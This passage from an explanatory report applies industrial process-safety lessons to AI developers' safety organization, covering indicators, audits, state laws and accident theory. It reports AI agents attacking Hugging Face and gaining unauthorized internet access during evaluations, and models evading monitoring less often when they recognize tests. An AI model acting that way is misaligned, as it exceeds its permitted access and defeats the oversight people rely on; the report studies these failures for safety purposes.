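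A structure that meets all six conditions is no longer purely embedded, because it needs a small central office to employ the specialists and hear their objections. It would also be slower, because some objections would be mistaken and a specialist with a protected job could hold up a launch over a trivial problem. A short deadline for answering each objection would limit the delay. At OpenAI, the July merger could meet most of these conditions without moving anyone back out of research, but the executive who also runs the research would have to give up the final say over safety specialists' careers.

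## Signs of safety erosion that outsiders can observe

Outsiders cannot see most of the conditions that make an embedded structure acceptable, such as who decides a safety specialist's pay. They mostly see departures, reorganizations, publication dates and policy documents. The oil industry had a similar problem. A low injury rate had misled BP's managers before the Texas City explosion, and the industry responded by standardizing what refineries measure.

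### Four tiers of indicators

The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts safety measurements into four tiers, from actual harm down to the condition of the safeguards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had called for such a standard, and the institute published the first edition in 2010 and the third in 2021.

| Tier | What it covers | Example | Who receives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
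| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | A leak that seriously harms people | The public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Equipment running beyond its safe limits | Employees |
| 4 | How well staff carry out safety tasks | Emergency drills completed | Employees |

The American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) explains how companies calculate the public figures. They multiply the number of events by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 people work in a year, and divide by the total hours worked. A refinery with three Tier 1 events in 2 million hours has a rate of 0.3. Companies can compare these rates because they all use the same definitions for Tier 1 and Tier 2. Each site chooses its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures to suit its equipment, and can choose whether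 to share them with its neighbours.

The public therefore gets mainly lagging indicators, while companies usually keep the leading ones internal. If AI developers did the same, outsiders would learn about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but only employees would know beforehand that nobody was monitoring the evaluation.

Even standardized figures can improve without any change in safety. When the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the institute revised their definitions in 2021, they moved outdoor spills of strong acids from Tier 1 to the lowest category of Tier 2. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events but "does not lessen the amounts of corrosives that have been released". The change had a reasonable basis, since such spills tended to do less damage than toxic or flammable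 ones. Still, anyone comparing the 2020 and 2022 figures without knowing about it could have mistaken its effect for an improvement in safety.

### What a mismatched pair means

HSG254, the British guide to process safety indicators, gives each critical safeguard one leading and one lagging indicator. For monitoring AI agents, the leading indicator could be the share of test runs that the monitoring covers. The lagging indicator could be the number of dangerous agent actions that the monitoring missed and somebody discovered later.

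HSE's reasoning implies that if a company monitors every run but agents still escape unnoticed, the monitoring probably doesn't work. If coverage is poor but nothing has gone wrong, the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the control that matters. The second conclusion seems risky where failures are rare, because the company may just have been lucky so far. NASA could have drawn the same conclusion about foam strikes.

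Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which a deviation is reported to senior managers. HSE says the management team should set it, rather than the person responsible for the activity. At OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff advised that a cyber evaluation could continue after a security alert, apparently without a fixed rule for when such an alert had to be escalated.

HSE recommends indicators partly because audits can be too infrequent to catch rapid change, or may check that the right procedures exist without checking that they work. It also advises companies to review their choice of indicators when they lose staff or expertise.

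### Whether indicators predict accidents

There is little evidence that these measures warn of disaster. *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature, found little published empirical research, and concluded that most published indicators are not "solid" enough. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, warns that even leading metrics are "not predictive of the future".

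Some of the best evidence comes from surveys of safety climate, meaning how much priority workers think their workplace gives to safety. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet, 2011) used a survey of 2,188 people at a company with 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse scores had more oil and gas leaks over the next 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. But installations with more leaks in the previous 12 months also had worse scores, so the workers may partly have been describing problems they had already seen.

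Safety climate surveys are harder to use as a warning at a single installation. *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk* (Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen, 2016) examined whether earlier surveys would have warned managers of three major close calls in the Norwegian offshore industry. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average a year before. The trends were so small that managers might not have acted on them.

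Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) had far more data in *Lagging or leading?*, which covered 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017. After adjusting for hours worked, they found that each additional near miss in one year was associated with 3 percent higher odds of a fatal event in the next. The figure was 4 percent for minor reportable injuries and 2 percent for injuries that led to missed workdays, while permanently disabling injuries showed no significant association. If a mine's yearly risk of a fatal event were 1 in 500, ten additional near misses would raise the estimate to only about 1 in 370.

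The study is mostly about ordinary accidents, since one person died in 392 of the 413 cases in which a mine had a fatal year. Its results therefore offer little evidence about explosions, and they do not show that the injury rate that misled BP is a reliable warning of them. Mines in the study also reported 67 percent more near misses in the year after a fatal event. Conditions may have stayed poor, or people may have become more willing to report. An increase in incident reports from an AI developer would be just as ambiguous.

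Indicators therefore seem somewhat informative when researchers compare many sites, and much less so when they look at one. There are only about five leading American AI developers, so outsiders are in nearly the same position as the manager of a single installation.

### Eight indicators for AI developers

| Indicator | Where outsiders find it | What a worsening value may mean | Innocent explanation | How a company can game it |
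|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover and vacancies in named safety posts | Press reports, company announcements | Lost experience or disputes with leadership | Better offers elsewhere, illness | Keep a title filled but remove its duties |
| Changes of reporting line | Leaked memos, announcements | Less independence | Earlier involvement in design | Leave the chart alone and cut the team's authority |
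| Days allowed to outside testers | Testers' reports, system cards | Less chance of finding dangerous capabilities | Automated tests, a minor update | Give long access to an early version only |
| Delay between release and system card | Publication dates | Unfinished tests or low priority for reporting | Slow editing | Call the release experimental, or publish a thin card on time |
| Safety's share of staff and compute | Leaks, occasional company statements | Safety work falling behind | Fast hiring in sales | Relabel product work as safety |
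| Direction of policy revisions | Published versions | Looser commitments | Removal of a rule that did not work | Tighten many small rules and loosen an important one |
| Who detects incidents | Incident reports, victims' statements | Weak internal monitoring | Victims know their own systems best | Publicize minor incidents found internally |
| Time to disclosure | Dates in incident reports | Reluctance or unclear responsibility | Repairs, warnings to victims | Delay the formal finding that starts the clock |

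CCPS says a good indicator should, among other things, give the same result when different trained people measure it and be independent of pressure for a particular outcome. The delay between a model's release and its system card can be measured consistently, because anyone can count the days between two dates. But it is vulnerable to pressure, because the company chooses what counts as a release, as Google did when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental.

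Safety's share of compute would probably be the most informative of the eight signs, but it is the hardest to obtain. The share of staff is somewhat easier to estimate but can mislead. If a company with 50 safety staff among 1,000 employees grows to 100 among 4,000, the share falls from 5 to 2.5 percent even though the team doubles. Whether the larger team is enough depends on how much it has to test and monitor.

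The number of days a developer gives outside testers is the best indicator that outsiders can sometimes get. It concerns a particular safeguard, and testers can report it, as METR did in general terms for o3. Readers would also need to know which version of the model the testers had and how many people tested it. Following HSE's advice, they could pair it with a lagging indicator, the number of serious flaws found after release that the tests were supposed to catch.

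An anonymous yearly survey of safety staff, run by someone outside the company, would also be useful. Offshore workers' survey answers gave some indication of later leaks, and safety staff's answers might reveal pressure that organization charts don't show. The results would be least reliable at a company where employees feared being fired for speaking freely.

### Testing the direction of policy revisions

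A company that loosens a safety rule may have learned that the rule was unnecessary, or it may be giving way to competition. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell these apart over many revisions. If the company is learning, its changes should follow new safety information. If deviance is becoming normal, the changes should follow competitive events, the rules' language should become more permissive, and provisions that let the company respond to rivals should become more entrenched.

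They suggest the test as future research and have not carried it out. A fair version would have roughly four steps:

1. Researchers collect every published version of each developer's safety framework and list the changes.
2. People who don't know the date or the company classify each change as tighter, looser or neutral.
3. Other researchers draw up separate lists of safety events, such as incidents and new test results, and competitive events, such as rivals' releases.
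4. The researchers check which kind of event the looser changes tend to follow, compared with dates chosen at random.

The comparison with random dates is essential because competitive events are so frequent. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each of which releases a major model every 110 days. The chance that at least one of them released a model in the 30 days before a random date is 1 − (80/110)⁴, or about 72 percent. Most revisions would therefore come within 30 days after a rival's release even if competition had no influence on them.

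Anthropic's revisions show how the test might work:

| Revision | Direction | What it appears to follow |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, dropping a trigger based on early signs of self-copying | Looser | A changed view of the risk |
| May 2025, excluding more malicious insiders from the security standard | Looser | Anthropic's own need to meet the standard that month |
| February 2026, making the promise to delay depend on competitors | Looser, with more public reporting | Competition and politics |
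| April 2026, letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | Tighter | Unclear |

The October 2024 change loosened the policy but fits learning, so whether a change loosens or tightens the policy isn't enough to distinguish learning from normalization. The February 2026 change closely matches what Barkett and colleagues expect from normalization, because it entrenched a provision about competitors. The May 2025 change fits neither category well, and the test would need a third category for changes that help a company meet its own deadlines. Four revisions are too few for any statistical conclusion, and this classification relies on Anthropic's stated reasons, which a company can choose with its critics in mind.

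OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, under way in August 2026, could be a useful case. It followed a serious safety incident but also came just before a major launch, so the timing alone will not show which of them prompted it. Stricter rules for research models in the new version would suggest that OpenAI had learned from the incident.

Barkett and colleagues also propose placing former employees' accounts on the same timeline. If several people who left at different times independently described the same standard weakening after uneventful launches, the case for normalization would be stronger. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence so far fits both interpretations.

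### Three indicators applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

The table covers January 2024 to July 2026. The last two rows concern break-ins by the companies' own models during testing, which both companies disclosed in July 2026.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of reporting line, including team closures | At least four, in May and October 2024 and February and July 2026 | Unknown |
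| Who detected the break-ins | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later | Anthropic, searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time to disclosure | 9 days from the start of the attack to discovery, then 1 day | About three months from the earliest case to discovery, then 6 days |

OpenAI looks unstable on the first indicator. An earlier move of the safety organization under a research leader, which TNW dates to less than two years before the July merger, brings the count to five. Three people also served as head of safety systems from 2024 to July 2026, the last as interim. Anthropic's entry is unknown, not zero, because little is public about where its safety staff report. OpenAI may look worse partly because its internal memos leak often, so outsiders know more about it.

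Anthropic took longer to disclose because it took much longer to discover what its models had done. But Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems, while Anthropic had no such announcement to alert it. Both developers told the public within a week of finding out.

OpenAI's disclosure delay also depends on which event it is measured from. An internal team saw agents with unauthorized internet access in late May, and OpenAI disclosed this on 26 August, so the delay is about three months if measured from that first warning.

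The last two indicators rest on a single group of incidents at each company. Erosion is a change over time, and there is no comparable case from 2024 or 2025 to show whether either company has become slower. The three indicators therefore show that OpenAI reorganized its safety work often and that both companies monitored their cyber evaluations poorly, but not that safety work at either company got worse.

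### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose that 80 percent of companies whose safety work is eroding frequently reorganize their safety teams, and that 50 percent of healthy companies do too. Suppose also that, before seeing this sign, an observer puts the chance that a particular company's safety work is eroding at 30 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

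Of 100 such companies, 30 are eroding, and 24 of those show the sign. Another 70 are healthy, and 35 of those show it too. So 59 companies show the sign and 24 of them are eroding. The observer's estimate should therefore rise from 30 percent to only 41 percent:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41

Healthy companies also reorganize, so a reorganization is weak evidence of safety erosion. If only 10 percent of healthy companies reorganized, the estimated probability of erosion would rise to 77 percent. Healthy companies might rarely have executives who overrule a safety specialist's documented objection without answering it, which would make this a stronger sign, but outsiders rarely learn of such cases.

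With the original numbers, the absence of the sign is slightly more informative than its presence. Six eroding companies and 35 healthy ones do not show it, so the estimated chance that a company without the sign is eroding falls to about 15 percent. This inference holds only if outsiders would have noticed the sign, which is doubtful at a secretive company.

Three independent signs, each as informative as the first, would raise the estimate to about 64 percent, but signs at a real company are seldom independent. OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to merge safety into research changed a reporting line, and the head of safety systems left afterward, creating a vacancy. The new reporting line, the departure and the vacancy largely reflect one event, so counting them as three separate signs would overstate the evidence.

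### What current law will reveal

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large frontier developers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), all three require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and give state officials reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk.

California and Illinois require a developer to publish its transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. A late system card could therefore break the law as well as being a warning sign, unless the developer can argue that an experimental release doesn't count. The Illinois report must also describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That description may not include how many days the evaluators had.

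Illinois's rules will also help with the policy-revision test, because developers there must publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Researchers could compare the justification with the events that preceded the change.

The public will learn less about incidents than state officials will. Under California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* dates to September 2025, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. Illinois gives them 72 hours, according to a fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft. From 2027 California will publish yearly anonymized incident reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Officials will be able to see which company was slow to notice or report an incident, but readers of the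 anonymized reports may not.

Under the European Union's code of practice, the person responsible for assuring the board about systemic risks could collect many of the indicators in the table, but would report them to directors, not the public. The EU's duty to report serious incidents does not cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits will begin in 2028, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit report must cover the developer's internal controls, its governance, and material deviations from the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within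 30 days of receiving it.

These audits could reveal that a developer left a safety post unfilled or skipped a review, if its framework required them. They are less useful when the framework is weak. The developer writes the framework, so it could loosen a rule, publish a justification and pass its next audit. Illinois also requires an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, with quarterly summaries to officers and directors. This gives embedded safety staff a way to reach the board, though outsiders will not see the summaries.

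None of these laws appears to require a developer to publish the number of its safety staff, their share of compute or their reporting lines.

### Deeper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a developer's whole organization as well as its models. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024. Some of his co-authors work at organizations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more demand for audits.

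The proposal has four assurance levels. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it for all frontier developers. The most advanced developers should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company.

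Depending on the level and purpose of the audit, auditors could interview staff and see records of compute allocation and governance decisions. Full reports would go to the board and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a summary. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee them and could withdraw their accreditation.

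Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would review fast-changing software continuously and add reviews after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident. They would assess governance and safety culture only periodically, because these change more slowly. That seems too infrequent for OpenAI or Meta, and a major reorganization of safety staff should probably prompt its own review.

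An auditor with this kind of access could have checked how much compute OpenAI's Superalignment team received each quarter. The public still depends on anonymous sources for those figures, more than two years after the team closed.

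## Where industrial lessons do not fit AI developers

Deeper audits would give outsiders more facts about AI developers, but would not show whether the accidents at NASA, BP and ValuJet are a good guide to what those facts mean. Barkett and colleagues make the fullest argument that older accidents are. In a September 2026 paper, they apply Diane Vaughan's work to frontier developers, using the *Challenger* launch, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, and the two 737 MAX crashes. They chose these cases because the records are so detailed.

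At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and much of the reactor's core melted. The operators had long handled small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them, because they could not treat every one as a crisis. Then several faults combined in a way their training had not covered, and contradictory instrument readings misled them about the state of the reactor.

Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in these accidents and look for each of them in AI development.

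| Mechanism | Clearest case | Where they see it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger* | Competition between developers, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | *Challenger* | Good benchmark scores and releases without a catastrophe |
| Structural secrecy, when hierarchy and division of labour keep information from people who could act | Three Mile Island | Safety findings that may not reach the people who decide on releases |
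| Erosion of independent oversight | 737 MAX | Developers that write, test and enforce their own safety policies |

The paper's case for weak oversight is its strongest, because anyone can read the developers' policies. Its evidence for structural secrecy is mostly public statements by researchers who left. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack would have been better evidence, but the paper cites that incident as an example of false assurance instead. The paper also claims that AI is in a worse position because all four mechanisms occur there together, whereas each older case involved only one. This is doubtful, because its own account of *Challenger* includes both schedule pressure and false assurance.

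Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. The full record of a drift toward disaster exists only after the disaster, so they propose a test based on policy revisions. Vaughan's case differs from AI because she studied machines whose faults people could inspect. AI developers also know much more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

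### What a safety culture can do

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also want AI developers to learn from old disasters, but they warn against treating safety culture as something to install like an operating system. (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance, and the title means that no score makes a harmful system safe.) A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organization has agreed beforehand to accept a short-term loss. Appointing an official critic has a similar weakness, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when others see the dissent as a formality.

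Their best positive example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Engineers and executives agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that must be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that allowance, new features have to wait. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

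An AI developer could make a rule similar to an error budget, such as starting no new agent evaluations in a month when agents have worked unmonitored for more than 1 percent of their hours. This rule would be harder to defend than an error budget, because an outage costs the company money immediately, while an unmonitored agent usually costs it nothing. Kroll and colleagues think regulation has to supply the commitment to safety when safety conflicts with a company's interests.

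### A technology without settled standards

Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" applies only where there is a norm to deviate from. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas was not supposed to erode the O-rings. Nobody has an agreed design for a safe frontier model, or decades of operating experience from which to derive one, so whatever developers currently do tends to become the standard. However, developers have written some norms themselves, such as OpenAI's rule about pausing within 30 minutes, which its staff probably broke in September. Where a developer had no rule, outsiders can criticize it for that, but not for normalizing deviance.

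Models are also harder to inspect than boosters. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but a strange answer from a model may signal danger or be ordinary behaviour. Inspecting the parts was not enough in older industries either. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, they produced a spurious signal. The software registered it as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would interact. Organizational faults are often easier to find than faults in a model. For example, anyone with access could have checked whether monitoring covered OpenAI's cyber evaluations.

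The pace of change is a more serious objection. A developer that reviews a reorganization after six months to a year, as the British procedure recommends, may have released one to three major models by then. But the tasks change more slowly than the models. Somebody always has to test for dangerous capabilities, watch the agents and combine the results, so a list of tasks and owners remains useful. Evidence about a particular model does go out of date, so Barkett and colleagues want each generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, however uneventful the previous releases were.

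### Tests that a model can recognize

A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem engineers do not face when they examine an O-ring. Suppose a model would try to evade monitoring in 2 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. If its successor has the same tendency but recognizes 95 percent of the tests, they will measure 0.1 percent. The company will see a tenfold improvement, even though the successor would still try to evade monitoring in 2 percent of real tasks.

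For a model that can recognize tests, a rising pass rate is weak evidence of safety unless its behaviour in ordinary use also improves. People also change their behaviour when observed. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the psychologist Tara Behrend described surgical students who performed unnaturally because an AI training system was recording their mistakes. But a refinery inspector can also examine pipes and gauges, whose condition does not change because someone is inspecting them, so the comparison with industrial inspection largely fails here.

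The objection that AI can do harm during development, before anyone has released a product, is weaker because dangerous tests are an old problem. Chernobyl's reactor exploded in connection with a planned safety test. According to Kroll and colleagues, the test had been delayed many hours into the night so that the plant could keep supplying factories that were trying to meet their quotas, and the late shift did not recognize the hazardous condition the delay caused. For AI, the main safety review does have to happen earlier, because a review just before release comes too late for a model that can attack other companies during its evaluation.

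### AI agents as part of the workforce

The shuttle programme's loss of 42 percent of its staff indicated how much capacity it had lost, because people did the work. At frontier developers, agents now do much of the work. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI used teams of agents to search its research systems for escape routes. A safety team that stays the same size may therefore get much more done than before, or it may fall behind because agents speed up research even more.

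Suppose agents double the output of a company's 100 safety staff but multiply the output of its 900 researchers by five. Safety staff would still make up 10 percent of the people, but they and their agents would do only about 4 percent of the work. Agents could instead increase the safety staff's share of the work, since much testing is repetitive and agents may be especially good at it.

Staff numbers still matter for the people who supervise the agents. At the same workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a study in which automating more tasks left fewer people with the experience to know when and how to intervene. A developer could lose this skill even if no employees left. Kroll and colleagues write that people who only watch an automated system tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. They cite the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors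 charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the cyclist.

Agents also make it harder to get an independent second opinion. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of dangerous errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent will get past both. Two copies of the same model may miss the same 10 percent. NASA had this problem with *Challenger*. Its managers were partly relying on a backup O-ring, but Leveson and colleagues note that the primary ring's failure led to the backup's.

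To judge whether a safety team is large enough, outsiders should ask how many alerts each experienced person handles, and whether a person or a different model checks the agents' work.

### Mixed research and mobile researchers

Most industries can distinguish safety work from production fairly easily. At an AI developer the two often overlap, as they did in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other industries have some overlap too, since backup systems and seat belts can encourage people to take more risks. But the overlap at AI developers makes safety's share of compute harder to interpret than NASA's safety budget. A rough test of whether work counts as safety is whether it could give the company a reason to delay a model. Testing for dangerous capabilities would count, but training a model to be more helpful usually would not.

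AI researchers can change employers much more easily than shuttle engineers, and many have publicly explained why they left. Kroll and colleagues say leading experts do move when they think a company is not serious about safety, which gives companies a reason to take it seriously. But speaking out may change nothing, as when José Garcia wrote to President Clinton about the shuttle contract. Easy exits can even make a company less safe, because the people who leave over safety are those most likely to have objected if they had stayed.

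### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports would be a biased source even if AI developers were exactly like refineries, because the reports cover only organizations that failed. The sociologist Charles Perrow adds in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that investigators who blame the conditions they find at a failed plant may miss another condition that was decisive, so nobody corrects it.

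Suppose 120 out of 200 companies reorganize their safety teams, and every company has a 2.5 percent chance of a serious accident whether it reorganizes or not. On average, five companies will have accidents, and three of those will have reorganized. Someone who reads only the accident reports will find a reorganization in most of them and may call it a warning sign, although it did not affect the risk.

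Hindsight can also distort judgments about how safe a plant was before an accident. Perrow mentions a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic release. After the release, they returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

Pilots warned about Reagan National Airport in Washington in 1991 and 1993, long before an airliner and a military helicopter collided there in January 2025. In *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?*, published in The New Atlantis, Ari Schulman points out that the public mostly hears about such warnings when they come true. Safety authorities cannot realistically act on all of them. Still, he does not excuse the FAA, because the official helicopter route and the landing path were only 15 feet apart vertically at their closest point, and anyone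 could have worked that out beforehand.

His example suggests asking, in the AI cases, whether a weakness would have looked serious to someone who did not know what happened next. Letting a highly capable model attempt hacking tasks without monitoring would have looked serious, but a new reporting line for safety staff would probably have looked like ordinary management.

### What a comparison group would look like

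Economists have compared restructured organizations with unchanged ones in the American nuclear industry. After electricity market reforms, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others. If, for example, emergency shutdowns fell from 2 to 1 a year at sold reactors and from 2 to 1.4 at the rest, the estimated effect of a sale would be 0.4 fewer shutdowns a year.

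She found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems with the data and methods in this research and found much smaller and less significant effects. It is therefore uncertain how much the sales helped, but these results give little support to the policymakers' fear. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a broader study that found no widespread safety lapses in the deregulated American airline and railway industries or the British nuclear industry. ValuJet was part of that airline industry, so commercial pressure can contribute to a disaster even while an industry as a whole gets safer.

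There are too few frontier developers to copy the reactor study, but a similar study could compare teams within one company. A developer that wants to move its testers into research could start with those who test one family of models and move the rest six months later. It would record, for both groups, the share of planned tests they finish before each release and the number of serious flaws that outsiders find afterwards. If the results got worse only in the group that moved, the move would be the likely cause.

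Researchers could also follow the dozen developers that have safety frameworks and compare those that reorganize in a given year with those that do not. This would be more systematic than noting that differently organized companies had similar break-ins. But companies often reorganize because something is already going wrong, so a harmless reorganization could look damaging.

### Perrow and high-reliability research

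Comparison groups could show which structure works better. Perrow's normal accident theory, developed after Three Mile Island, started a long dispute about whether any structure can be good enough.

Perrow classifies systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that nobody anticipated. In a tightly coupled system, failures spread before people can stop them. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can easily replace an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later a combination of small failures will defeat its safeguards, however hard people try. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because the system makes it inevitable, even if it is rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add complexity.

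He also sees a dilemma in organizing such a system. Its tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system, but its complexity requires leaving decisions to the operators who understand the details. He would abandon some of the most dangerous systems or redesign them completely.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers responded by studying organizations such as the aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that Reason mentions. They attributed these organizations' reliability to a preoccupation with failure, training, and the freedom of front-line staff to act. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends similar norms for people who study AI safety.

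Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, but airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks much lower on his chart, although it has always been dangerous. The high-reliability researchers picked organizations with good records, which introduces the opposite bias from studying only accidents. They watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could cancel flights in bad weather. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years and exists to keep aircraft apart. Staff in both settings knew almost everything technical about their work. Frontier developers share none of these conditions, and Bourrier (2011) notes that each theory originally applied to only a narrow set of cases.

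Moving safety teams around would achieve little if frontier AI were both complex and tightly coupled. It is certainly complex, as the agents' improvised message board showed, but so far it seems less tightly coupled. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days and the flagged training run in September for hours, so people had time to intervene and a better organization could have limited the harm. Perrow thinks that large mistakes caused *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl and that all three were avoidable, so even on his theory organizations can prevent some major accidents.

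Some statistical evidence also suggests that management decisions matter. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a significant relationship between their reliability and their resources, which managers control. But reliability is different from safety. Leveson and colleagues give the example of reactors of Chernobyl's design, which had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

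Engineers can also choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so people can correct a mistake in time. An AI developer can similarly isolate its agents from one another and from the internet. Isolating them will become harder if agents act faster and more of the economy depends on them.

Aircraft carriers offer a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, which Leveson and colleagues say works because aborting almost always leaves the aircraft safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. Pausing a training run or evaluation is more like aborting a carrier landing, because it delays work but rarely creates a new danger. A developer can therefore let any on-call employee pause one and reserve the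 decision to restart for someone who can see the whole system. Switching off a released model that hospitals depend on would need more thought, because doing so could itself cause harm.

### Which lessons carry over

The lessons that carry over unchanged are about how people divide work and respond to pressure. The others need changing because they are based on assumptions about the technology or the workforce that are no longer true.

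| Industrial lesson | Verdict | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner for every safety task before reorganizing | Carries over | The same |
| Keep safety staff's budget and careers independent of the managers they check | Carries over | The budget includes compute |
| Make those who want to proceed show that it is safe | Carries over | The same |
| Check that contractors understand and follow the rules | Carries over | Includes data centres and builders of test environments |
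| Hold a safety review before operation | Needs changing | Hold one before risky training and evaluations too |
| Review a reorganization after six months to a year | Needs changing | Review it after the next major model |
| Track the number of safety staff | Needs changing | Track experienced supervisors and their workload |
| Have someone check the work twice | Needs changing | Use a person or a different model for the second check |
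| Treat good test results as a leading indicator | Needs changing | Compare them with behaviour in real use |
| Derive safety rules from decades of operation | Fails | There is no such record |
| Copy high-reliability organizations as a whole | Fails | The technology is too new and changes too fast |
| Wait for major accidents to reveal what needs fixing | Fails | The first one may be too large |

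Airlines and refineries became safer partly by investigating disasters and changing their rules afterwards. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or to reconstruct. Developers will have to learn as much as they can from smaller incidents, which makes it more harmful that nobody outside OpenAI knows why the warning in May went no further.
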